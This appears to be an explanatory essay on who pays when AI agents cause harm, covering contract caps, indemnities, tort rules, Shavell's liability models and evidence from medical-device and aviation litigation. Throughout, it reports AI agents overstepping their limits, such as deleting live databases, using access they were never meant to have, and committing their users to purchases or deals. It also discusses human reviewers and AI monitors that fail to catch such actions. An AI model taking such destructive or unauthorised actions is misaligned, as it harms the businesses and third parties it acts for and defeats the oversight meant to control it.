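Meta's separate terms for its Business Agents, which answer customers' questions on services such as WhatsApp, require the business to indemnify Meta for claims arising from their use. National Law Review gives the example of an agent that misstates a refund policy. The business could face the customer's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence.

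Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI revised its terms for ChatGPT Business Hub, a service for businesses that appear in ChatGPT. Under the revised terms, businesses give up certain claims arising from their own agents. One lawyer told Digiday that a customer could still sue for damages, though it might not be practical.

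### A $2 million loss and a $60,000 cap

Suppose a booking company pays a developer $60,000 a year for an agent, and the contract caps the developer's liability at twelve months' fees. The agent deletes the live database. The company spends $300,000 rebuilding it, loses $1.1 million in profit and owes its customers $600,000, for a total loss of $2 million.

The booking company first has to show that the developer is liable, which is hard if the developer supplied the agent "as is" and told customers to check its work. Even then, the contract may exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, as Meta's Business Agent terms do. That could leave only the $300,000 spent on rebuilding. The cap reduces this to $60,000, or 3% of the total loss, and the company bears the other $1.94 million. If the agent had been a beta product under Anthropic's business terms, the company could recover at most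 $1,000.

Anthropic's consumer cap and Meta's business cap limit what the developer owes, but not what the customer owes under an indemnity. Suppose a third party harmed in the same accident wins $400,000 from the developer. If the booking company's indemnity covers that claim without a cap, the company has to reimburse the developer and takes a net loss of $2.34 million before legal fees, more than it would have lost otherwise.

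The booking company can use the same kind of clause against its own customers. If its terms cap what it owes them at a month's fees, the customers may have to bear most of the $600,000. They probably know even less about the agent than the booking company does.

### Where the clauses stop working

The dental patient and the laboratory never agreed to any of these terms, so a cap or disclaimer doesn't limit their claims in tort.

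Courts also refuse to enforce some clauses against people who agreed to them. US states generally don't let a company exclude liability for intentional harm, and many don't let it do so for gross negligence (extreme carelessness). In 2025, the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury either. But courts usually enforce a clear cap between two businesses when the carelessness was ordinary. To get past the cap, the booking company might need evidence that the developer knew its agent was destroying databases and sold it anyway.

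British consumers have more protection than American ones. The UK version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) doesn't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by the company's negligence. It also makes the company responsible for foreseeable losses, whereas the US version disclaims damages "even if the damages are foreseeable". But it caps liability for most financial losses at £100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater. A British user whose agent deleted a year's work might recover little more than an American would.

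In UK business contracts, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires suppliers to use reasonable care and skill. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that a supplier can meet this duty by developing an agent carefully, even if the agent then makes mistakes. Suppliers often replace the duty with a promise to follow "good industry practice". The article suggests this might include testing before deployment, starting with tightly restricted agents, and logging incidents. A deployer with such a promise could sue over poor testing, although damages might be capped.

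A new clause may also not bind a customer if the developer adds it without telling them. In 2007, the Ninth Circuit held that a customer of the phone company Talk America wasn't bound by new terms it had posted on its website without notifying him. Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) uses the case to argue that companies should draw attention to important changes and get customers to agree to them specifically. Customers who clicked "accept" after a clear notice have a weak defence, even if they didn't read the terms.

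Large customers can negotiate, but LegalVision's *AI Service Agreements*, a guide for Australian businesses, warns that most AI providers' standard terms are not negotiable. If the booking company negotiated a cap of five times its annual fees, it could recover up to $300,000, which is only 15% of its loss.

The most useful term to negotiate may be what the agent is allowed to do. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) recommends a schedule that lists the systems an agent may access, the actions it may take and the points at which a person must approve them. The advice is for sellers, who want to avoid responsibility for unexpected actions, but drawing up the schedule would also make the buyer think about access before deployment. If the dental firm had drawn one up, it might have noticed that the password gave access to the live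 database.

### When an agent's promise binds the business behind it

An agent can also cost its user money by agreeing to a contract. In the US, the main law on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start or respond to a transaction without a person's review. Two of these agents can make a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms.

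The Act's drafters wrote in their official comments that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and that courts could interpret the definition accordingly. Someone whose agent orders 500 dental chairs overnight therefore can't cancel the order just because nobody was watching. Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos while he was asleep, and the Act would not have released him for that reason alone.

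Under the Act, an individual who makes an error when dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly and return what they received without having benefited from it. The rule covers a shopper who types 100 instead of 10. But it applies to errors "made by the individual", and it isn't clear whether that includes an error by the shopper's own AI agent.

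Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies. It helps the party that made the mistake most when the other side should have known that something was wrong. In 2023, a man got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new SUV for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding, but the dealer didn't sell him the car. A seller might also have reason to question an order for 500 chairs from a ten-person firm, but probably not an order for five.

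A business can be liable for false information as well as for purchases. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case, began when Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after their grandmother died. The chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought tickets, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

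The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the information was accurate. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) notes that having the correct policy elsewhere on the site didn't help Air Canada. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

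The decision doesn't bind US courts, though Dickinson Wright expects them to reach the same result. The award was small, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to many people. If 10,000 travellers had each lost as much as Moffatt, the damages would have been about C$6.5 million. The tribunal didn't consider whether Air Canada could recover anything from a supplier. If the supplier's contract had a standard liability cap, the airline might have recovered very little.

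### Who can prevent the harm, and who gets the bill

The booking company controls the agent's access and its own backups, but only the developer can change how the agent works. National Law Review objects to Meta's clause because the customer can see the least of how the model behaves but bears the consequences.

Making deployers pay gives them a reason to take precautions whose value they can judge. The booking company bears $1.94 million of the loss, so a separate backup costing $2,000 a year that would prevent that loss is worth buying if the chance of such an accident is above about 1 in 970 a year. The company can see that this is probably a good deal without knowing the precise failure rate. Paying someone $60,000 a year to watch the agent is harder to justify, because even if they caught every mistake, the chance of an accident would have to be above about 3% a year. If the company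 can't tell whether the chance is 3% or 0.03%, making it bear more of the loss doesn't help it decide whether to pay for monitoring.

The cap also weakens the developer's reason to fix the agent. Suppose 100 companies like this one each have a 1% chance of the same accident in a year. Together they can expect to lose $2 million that year, but the developer can expect to pay them at most $60,000. A $500,000 repair that prevented the accidents would save the companies four times its cost in the first year. Avoiding those payments gives the developer little reason to make the repair, though it might still do so to protect its reputation, as Railway seems to have done.

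Some contracts require human oversight. From 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy requires it for high-impact decisions that affect people's rights and wellbeing, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that this covers high-risk uses in areas such as health, law and finance, and that the person must have the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. Business customers indemnify Anthropic for claims related to use that breaks the policy, so a clinic that let Claude make such decisions alone could have to pay for a patient's claim against Anthropic.

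That gives the clinic a direct financial reason to keep a person involved. It probably doesn't give the dental-software firm one, because clearing duplicate records isn't obviously a high-impact decision about anyone. Even at the clinic, the rule would prevent little harm if the reviewer approved recommendations as readily as most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command.

Most standard terms don't make liability depend on oversight in this way. Anthropic's consumer terms make individual users of Claude Code responsible even for what it does in auto mode, which is now the default. Some users may respond by checking its actions more closely, but others will never read the clause, or will read it and be unable to tell how much risk they have accepted.

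## How should liability change the decision to deploy, in theory?

Contracts and tort law determine who pays after an accident, but a company decides earlier whether to deploy an agent, based on what it expects to pay. Economists' standard model of this decision, much of it developed by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, treats liability as a price for causing harm.

In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell starts with a potential injurer who can spend an amount x on care, meaning precautions against an accident. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h. The best amount of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If the injurer has to pay for all the harm, that sum is also their own expected cost, so they choose the same amount out of self-interest.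 If they expect to pay only a fraction s of the harm, their liability share, they minimise x + s·p(x)h and take less care.

### An agent that saves $20 a task

Suppose an agent saves a company $20 each time it does a task. In 1 of every 2,000 tasks, it does $50,000 of harm to a third party, so the expected harm is $25 a task. For $8 a task, the company can have a person review the agent's actions before they take effect. Review prevents 80% of the harm, which leaves an expected $5 a task.

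When everyone's gains and losses are counted, the agent produces a net gain of $7 a task with review (20 − 8 − 5) and a net loss of $5 a task without it (20 − 25). The company counts only its own share of the harm, s. It gains 20 − 25s without review and 12 − 5s with it, so it skips review when s is below 0.4.

If reviewers click through the prompts and stop only 20% of the harm, the company gains 12 − 20s with review. Review is then always worse for the company than running the agent unmonitored, because it costs $8 and prevents $5 of harm. The company therefore runs the agent unmonitored when s is below 0.8 and otherwise doesn't deploy it.

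| Liability share s | Company's gain per task, unmonitored | With review that stops 80% | With review that stops 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $12 | $12 |
| 0.2 | $15 | $11 | $8 |
| 0.4 | $10 | $10 | $4 |
| 0.6 | $5 | $9 | $0 |
| 0.8 | $0 | $8 | −$4 |
| 1 | −$5 | $7 | −$8 |

Even a company that pays for all the harm should buy this review only if it prevents at least 32% of that harm (8 ÷ 25). Among Anthropic's testers, 13.6% refused the dangerous command. If the company's reviewers did no better, more liability would give it a reason to stop using the agent, but not to keep the reviewers.

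The company might also replace human reviewers with an AI monitor. Suppose a monitor costs 50 cents a task and stops 89% of the harm, the rate in the same experiment. It pays for itself once s is above about 0.02, and at full liability the company gains $16.75 a task, more than twice what it gains with good human reviewers. The real rate could be much lower, but those reviewers would be the better choice only if the monitor stopped less than half of the harm. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm as cheaply as possible, so it could lead them to run more agents with no person watching.

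### Care, and how much to use the agent

The table assumes strict liability, under which the company owes its share no matter how careful it was. Most US accident law uses negligence instead. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives the two rules create.

With good reviewers, review costs $8 a task and prevents $20 of harm, so Learned Hand's test would require it. A company that reviews every task has taken reasonable care, so it gains $12 a task and owes nothing for the harm its reviewers miss. If it skips review, it gains 20 − 25s, so it chooses review when s is above 0.32, compared with 0.4 under strict liability. Negligence gives the company a stronger reason to review tasks, because doing so removes all of its liability instead of only part of it.

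Negligence does much less to control how much of a risky activity people do, which economists call the activity level. In Shavell's example, a careful driver owes nothing to the pedestrians she injures, so she has no reason to consider their injuries when she decides whether to go for a drive on a whim. If drivers had to pay for every accident, they would drive carefully and also drive less. Taxi companies would raise their fares to cover the cost, and people would take fewer taxis.

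An agent's activity level is the number of tasks the company gives it. With good reviewers, a task is worth giving to the agent only if it saves more than $13, which covers $8 for review and $5 for the remaining harm. A company that is strictly liable for all the harm will give the agent only those tasks. Under negligence, it will use the agent for any task that saves more than $8. For every 10,000 tasks that save between $8 and $13, the agent does $50,000 of harm on average, and the victims bear it.

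Bad reviewers make the gap much wider. Reasonable care doesn't require a company to spend $8 to prevent $5 of harm, so it can run the agent unmonitored without being negligent, unless it also neglected a cheaper precaution such as a restricted password. It gains $20 a task, while third parties lose $25. A higher s wouldn't help, because the company isn't liable. A court could in principle hold that deploying the agent at all was careless, but Shavell explains that courts mostly judge only how carefully a company acts, perhaps because they would struggle to work out the right amount of an activity.

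Courts also can't require precautions they can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks her mirror. An agent's log may show that a reviewer clicked "approve", but not whether he read the request. Under strict liability, the company has a reason to make sure he reads it, because the company pays for the harm caused by anything he misses.

Strict liability also has a weakness when victims can help prevent accidents. If drivers pay for all the harm, pedestrians have less reason to look before they cross. Courts can restore that reason by denying compensation to careless victims, but careful pedestrians, who are still compensated, will walk too much. Shavell proved that no rule based only on how careful each side was can get both sides' care and activity right. With AI agents, the injurer's activity is probably more important to control, because a dental laboratory can hardly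 reduce its exposure to agents it has never heard of.

US courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that the second condition is a mistake. If courts keep that condition, strict liability will become harder to apply to AI agents as more companies use them, even though the total harm will probably grow.

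### What lowers the liability share

A company pays nothing if nobody sues it. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (2005), Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan list several reasons why a victim might not sue. The victim may be unable to identify the injurer or prove what caused the harm, may miss the deadline to sue, or may expect a lawsuit to cost more than it could recover.

The cost of suing matters most when many people each lose a little. If an agent costs one laboratory $50,000, the laboratory may well sue. If it overcharges 5,000 travellers by $10 each, hardly any of them will sue alone. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, similarly argues in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that tort law works well when a driver hits someone but badly for the car's pollution, which harms many people slightly.

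Shavell shows how much harm can go unprevented when suing is too expensive. Suppose an accident that does $100 of harm is certain unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which would cut the probability to 1%. Suing costs the victim $200, so the victim won't sue and the injurer won't spend the dollar. If the injurer expected a lawsuit, it would take care, and the expected total cost of care, harm and litigation would be $4 instead of $100.

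Courts' rules of proof can also lower s. Suppose three companies' agents could all have merged the laboratory's orders, and no log shows which one did. Each company has a one-in-three chance of being responsible, so the laboratory can't show that any of them more likely than not caused the harm. If the companies expect this, s is zero for all three. Some courts have instead made each defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm, which Shavell finds can restore the incentive to take care. Other rules, such as the economic-loss rule, exclude certain kinds of harm from liability.

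Contracts change each company's share of a third party's claim. If the deployer, the coding agent's maker and the model's developer each expect to pay a third, the deployer skips review, even though the three companies together pay for all the harm. Shavell finds that strict liability has this problem whenever several injurers act separately. If an indemnity makes the deployer pay for everything, the deployer chooses review, but the developer's share falls to zero. That is bad for society if the developer could have fixed the model for a few cents a task.

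When the victims are a company's own customers, market pressure can sometimes make the company careful even without liability. Shavell uses the example of food poisoning. If diners knew how risky each restaurant was, they would avoid the dirty ones. If they know only the average risk, a clean restaurant can't charge more than a dirty one, so no restaurant has a reason to spend money on hygiene unless it is liable. Most buyers of AI agents know at most the average risk, because developers rarely publish failure rates. Capping what a developer owes them therefore removes an incentive that competition is unlikely to replace.

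A company's share can also be too high. If it expected to pay more than 2.4 times the harm, perhaps because of punitive damages, it would give up the agent even with good reviewers, and everyone together would lose $7 a task. But the share, s, is an average over all the harm the company does, so it can be low despite a few huge verdicts if most victims never sue.

### Companies that can't pay, and very large accidents

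A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) argues that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they would lose everything either way.

In the worked example, a company with $15,000 in assets can pay at most 30% of the damages from a $50,000 accident, so it skips review. Under strict liability, review would be worthwhile only if the company had at least $20,000. Under negligence, $16,000 would be enough, because a company that reviews owes nothing for an accident. Shavell concludes more generally that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence.

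Later work qualifies that conclusion. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a careless company can escape liability if it shows that the accident would have happened anyway. If the company in the example owed nothing for accidents that a reviewer would have missed, the threshold under negligence would rise to $20,000, the same as under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that companies take more care under strict liability than under negligence when care costs money. A company that expects to lose all its money in a lawsuit gives up less by spending some of it on care first. This effect should be small if the chance of an accident is small.

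The problem grows with the size of the accident, even if the expected harm stays the same. Suppose the agent instead does $50 million of harm in 1 of every 2 million tasks, so the expected harm is still $25 a task. A company with $500,000 in assets could have paid for the $50,000 accident in full, so it would have chosen review. It can pay only 1% of the $50 million. It now gains $19.75 a task by running the agent unmonitored and $11.95 with review, so it drops the reviewers. It would need $20 million in assets to choose review.

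The company is unlikely to correct this decision through experience. At 10,000 tasks a year, it would expect one accident every 200 years, and in the meantime it would make more money than a careful competitor.

Large companies have the same problem. Shavell describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that considers building a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. It may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety. The law can also create the problem. The Price-Anderson Act, a US law of 1957, caps liability for nuclear accidents at the most insurance the industry can get, even if an accident does more damage than that (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*).

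Companies that can't pay also respond differently from companies that victims rarely sue successfully. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that the two problems have the same effect on care only when care changes the probability of an accident but not its size, and spending on care doesn't reduce what is left to pay victims. Suppose a separate backup would cut the damage from $50 million to $5 million. The company with $500,000 goes bankrupt either way, so the backup saves it nothing. A rich company that victims successfully sue only once in a hundred accidents would save an average of $450,000 per accident. A judgment-proof company therefore has no financial reason to limit the damage unless the remaining damage would be less than the company can pay.

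Insurance could help, but judgment-proof companies have less reason to buy it. Shavell calculates that if someone with $30,000 in assets insured against the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have paid. If a company does buy insurance, how that affects its care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can check that an agent has a read-only password and charge less for it, but it can't easily check whether reviewers read the prompts, so a fully insured company has less reason to make them do it.

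Some harms are too large for any insurance policy to cover. Weil believes coverage is currently limited to around $10 billion, which would pay for roughly a thousand deaths at the values US regulators use. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) counts companies' inability to pay and their chance of escaping a lawsuit among the main factors in choosing between liability and safety regulation. Weil would instead raise s with punitive damages.

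### A reviewer who takes the blame

A company can also lower its share by having someone else take the blame. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people who work alongside automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the system protects the technology by taking the blame for its failures, despite having had only limited control over it.

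One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this explanation hid the roles of the control room's designers and of managers who had ignored repeated trouble with the filter that clogged that morning.

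Blaming an employee usually doesn't save the employer money in a US civil case, because of vicarious liability. Uber's safety driver was held criminally responsible for the Tempe crash, but Uber still settled with the victim's family. A developer has more to gain from blaming a customer who clicked "approve". The Miami jury put two thirds of the blame for the Autopilot crash on the driver. In the worked example, a company that expected to pay only the remaining third of the damages, with no punitive damages, would skip review.

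A nominal reviewer can also help a company look careful. Suppose the company pays someone $1 a task to click through the prompts, which stops 20% of the harm, and courts accept this as reasonable care. The company then owes nothing and gains $19 a task, compared with $12 under proper review. Once harm to others is counted, however, the nominal reviewer produces a net loss of $1 a task, while proper review produces a net gain of $7. If courts asked what share of planted dangerous commands the reviewer caught, the company would have a reason to pay for the better review.

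### Does liability discourage testing?

In the model so far, the company knows that its agent fails once in 2,000 tasks. If it wrongly believes the rate is 1 in 20,000, it expects $2.50 of harm per task and won't pay $8 for review, even if it is liable for all the harm. Overconfidence here has the same effect as dividing s by ten. Crane and Lemkin were in a similar position because they didn't know what their agents could reach.

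Liability can give a company a reason to test an agent. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is harmless and a 50% chance that it fails once in 1,000 tasks, and a test would reveal which. If s is 0.3, the company runs the untested agent unmonitored and expects to gain $12.50 a task. With the test, it gains $20 a task if the agent is harmless. If the agent is dangerous, it adds review and gains $9. The average is $14.50, so the test is worth $2 a task. If s is 0.2 or less, the test is worth nothing, because the company would not add review whatever the result.

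The test is worth less to the company if victims can use the result in court. Suppose a bad result in the company's files would raise s to 0.7 by making carelessness easier to prove. The company would then gain only $5 a task from the dangerous agent. Its average gain with the test would fall to $12.50, the same as without testing, so it would have no reason to run even a free test.

Logs can have a similar effect. If keeping a log raised s from 0.3 to 0.7 for the original agent, the company would switch to proper review and its gain would fall from $12.50 to $8.50 a task. The company would therefore prefer not to keep the log, even though everyone together would be $12 a task better off if it did. These shares are invented, but California's suit against OpenAI does rely partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Shavell also warns that excusing injurers for accidents they couldn't have foreseen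 gives them less reason to find out about risks.

The main reply is that failing to test can itself be negligent. If a court would treat the company as careless for not testing, and this raised its share to 0.7, the untested agent would be worth only $8.50 a task. The test would then be worth $4 a task, even if victims could obtain the result.

US courts can take this approach. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't carry one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a company that skipped a cheap test couldn't defend itself by showing that its competitors skipped it too. In the example, testing the agent and adding review if it proved dangerous would prevent an average of $20 of harm per task and add an average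 of $4 in review costs. Over 10,000 tasks, the net saving of $16 per task would justify spending up to $160,000 on the test.

Kierans and colleagues also argue that good records reduce liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation can do this. The argument is plausible for a company that finds a problem and fixes it, or that can prove from its log that another company's agent merged the laboratory's orders. It is much weaker for one that finds a problem and deploys the agent anyway. Nuclear operators are also closely regulated, so most can't choose to keep no records, as a ten-person software firm often can.

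The threat of liability for not testing is weakest when failures are rare, because the victim must usually show that a test would have prevented the harm. A hundred rehearsals have less than a 10% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. Finding it becomes more likely than not after about 700 rehearsals, but the failure that occurs once in 2 million tasks would take about 1.4 million. A victim would have a stronger case if they could point to a cheap test for a known danger. The dental firm, for example, could have left a stray password in a sealed copy of its system and seen whether the agent used it.

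## Do liability and insurance change what companies deploy in practice?

Companies may not respond to liability as the model predicts. They can misjudge how likely victims are to sue, or leave a market instead of making their products safer. The best evidence comes from older industries where liability changed suddenly, because researchers could compare affected companies with similar unaffected ones.

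### Implant makers who lost their suppliers

In 1990 Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw-joint implants, filed for bankruptcy after widespread problems with its products. Patients had little hope of getting money from Vitek, so many sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied it with a polymer. A big maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and patients sued the silicone suppliers. Suppliers had long told implant makers that testing the devices was the makers' job. After the lawsuits, a growing number of suppliers stopped selling to all implant makers, even those whose products had caused no trouble.

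Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured how this affected invention. They compared US patents on implants with US patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. Afterwards, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, and the gap widened over time.

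The loss of suppliers seems to explain the fall in implant patents better than a loss of interest among patients and doctors after the scandals. US companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which faced the same demand but could more easily buy materials abroad. The suppliers' own patenting didn't measurably fall, even at DuPont, because implants were only a small part of their business.

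In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, though they don't subtract the value of any avoided injuries.

They think the same could happen in AI, where a few large suppliers sell a general-purpose input to many small companies that would go bankrupt if they caused serious harm. The dental-software firm is one such company, and a patient who couldn't collect from it would seek compensation from the model's developer. However, agents matter far more to AI developers than implants did to DuPont, so a developer is unlikely to abandon them and more likely to restrict their riskiest uses. Anthropic's rule requiring human oversight of high-impact decisions is a mild example,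 although Anthropic may have had reasons other than liability.

### Fewer new products, or safer ones?

Patent counts don't show whether the missing implants would have helped people or hurt them. Liability can also encourage invention, because a company that pays for injuries has a reason to design a safer product. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found both effects in data on large US companies in the 1980s. They estimated that liability costs raised spending on product research by 15% at the average level of those costs. At very high levels, liability reduced innovation.

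This study compared different companies at one point in time, so companies with ambitious new products may have both spent more on research and paid more for insurance. Later work by Galasso and Luo, which followed changes in state law, supports the same conclusion. When states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, patenting of medical devices fell. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits seem to have wanted fewer devices that prevent injuries. If deployers of AI agents are similar, making them liable would increase demand for AI monitors and restricted passwords, giving developers more reason to build them.

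Ongoing lawsuits may affect companies differently from the fear of future ones. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Competitors selling the same type of device slowed down about half as much. None of the companies slowed down in other product areas or filed fewer patents overall, and new products recovered from about the second year after the lawsuits ended.

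The companies apparently kept inventing but delayed selling their new designs. One reason is that a redesign can help claimants argue that the old design was defective. An AI developer might delay a fix for the same reason, and a seven-year delay would span many generations of models. But a developer can often change software without a regulator's permission, and Railway extended its deletion delay within days of the PocketOS accident.

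Galasso and Luo also found signs that the new devices were safer. Devices that companies introduced during or after the lawsuits had fewer reports of injury or death, and such reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. The companies also focused more on safety in their patents. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the delay, because nobody knew how many patients had used each device, and doctors may have avoided using the newer devices in their sickest patients.

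The same study provides rare evidence on whether publishing reports of failures leads to lawsuits. Device makers must report injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes most of the reports in a database. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about a hundred types of device submit some reports in quarterly summaries that it didn't publish, which kept about 5.8 million reports hidden. Lawsuits were more likely when there were more public reports, but additional hidden reports made no difference.

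This supports the worry that a company which publishes its agents' failures will pay for more of the harm than one which keeps quiet.

Courts may also be harder on new products than on old ones. In an experiment by Viscusi that Galasso and Luo cite, judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. If courts treat AI agents this way, a company could face more liability for using an agent than for employing people who make more mistakes. This would discourage the company from replacing those people with the agent, even if doing so would prevent harm.

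Publicity can lead companies to change their products without court action. After news coverage of accidents in which CT scanners gave patients too much radiation, makers across the industry developed more features to limit the dose, according to another study by Galasso and Luo. Replit and Railway also improved their products after public complaints, so a safer product doesn't prove that liability caused the improvement.

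### Pilots who could no longer sue

US makers of small aircraft nearly went out of business while crash victims could sue them over planes of any age. Shipments fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. That year, the General Aviation Revitalization Act ended most product liability claims against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Shipments recovered to 2,816 in 2000, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, considered the Act the most important cause, but also credited the strong economy and the new popularity of shared ownership.

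GAO's *General Aviation* (2001) reports that accidents also fell, from about 10 to about 7 per 100,000 flight hours between 1982 and 1998. Twelve of those years came before the Act, so the drop is weak evidence about the Act's effect on safety.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses a better comparison. Under the Act, owners lost the right to sue a plane's manufacturer once the plane turned 18, even though its design hadn't changed. In a sample of 20,000 aircraft, planes past the cut-off had fewer accidents than those that hadn't reached it. Their owners flew them less, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013) reports that, in the published version, the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, largely because people flew somewhat less and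 in different conditions.

So people took more care when they could no longer recover their losses from someone else. Economists use the term moral hazard for the opposite effect, in which protection makes people less careful. A company that buys an agent under terms capping the developer's liability is, like the pilot of a 19-year-old plane, less able to recover its losses from the maker, so it too might use the agent less or watch it more closely.

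But a pilot knows that a crash could kill him, whereas Crane and Lemkin didn't know what their agents could reach. Helland and Tabarrok also didn't test whether manufacturers design new planes less carefully when their liability will end after 18 years. They chose the cut-off because it held the design constant. Their results therefore support making users bear some of the loss when users control the risk, but not letting a developer escape liability for a fault that only the developer can fix.

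### What is known about AI

Unlike the aviation and medical studies, surveys about AI agents generally don't isolate a change in liability. Most managers in G2's survey called risk and liability the biggest constraint on scaling AI, but they may have been thinking of an outage or a lost customer. They may also have worried about lawsuits and deployed the agents anyway. It would be more revealing to ask managers which agents their companies had decided not to deploy, and whether they would have deployed them if the developer had promised to cover any claims.

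Lawsuits involving AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures from the insurance broker Gallagher in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). AI use also grew, so a given use may not have become more likely to lead to a lawsuit. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, says most cases so far have concerned copyright and other intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or statements to investors. A business can learn little from these cases about its chances of having to pay for a deleted database.

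Some of the claims are large. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because AI-generated search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the company blames the summaries for $25 million of lost sales in 2024. However, the case is about false statements rather than an agent's actions.

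The best-known evidence that penalties fail to deter careless use of AI comes from lawyers who cite invented court decisions. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The fine made news worldwide, and a lawyer can check whether a case exists in a few minutes. Yet by the end of 2025, courts had dealt with hundreds of similar filings. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had not been enough.

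A lawyer short of time might still think the gamble worthwhile. If not checking saves him $100 of work and he sees a 1% chance of a $5,000 fine, the fine costs him only $50 on average. The risk to his reputation should deter him, unless he thinks the AI system is so reliable that he runs almost no risk. In that case even a severe penalty will have little effect.

These cases show that many professionals will skip a quick check even when they are personally responsible for the result. They don't show that penalties fail, because nobody counts the lawyers who started checking. If ten times as many lawyers used AI and courts saw five times as many invented citations, the rate per user would have halved. The problem is harder with AI agents, because checking their work often takes more effort and a court may never learn of the mistake.

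### How a premium could reward monitoring

A company may ignore a lawsuit that might happen in ten years, but it has to pay its insurance premium this year. If the premium depends on how the company uses its agents, the company can see what it would save by being more careful.

Suppose the dental-software firm's agent has a 1 in 200 chance each year of doing $2 million of harm to other people, all of which the firm would owe. The expected harm is $10,000 a year. An insurer that covers the whole amount might add 40% for its costs and profit, and charge $14,000. If an AI monitor would stop 80% of these accidents, the expected harm would fall to $2,000 and the premium to $2,800. The firm would save $11,200 a year, so a monitor costing $5,000 would be worth buying.

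Without insurance, the firm would probably not buy the monitor. If it has only $200,000 in assets, the monitor would save it an average of $800 a year. It would also have little reason to pay $14,000 for insurance against an accident that would cost it an average of only $1,000 a year. It might still buy a policy if its clinics insisted on one or if the law required one, as some reformers propose.

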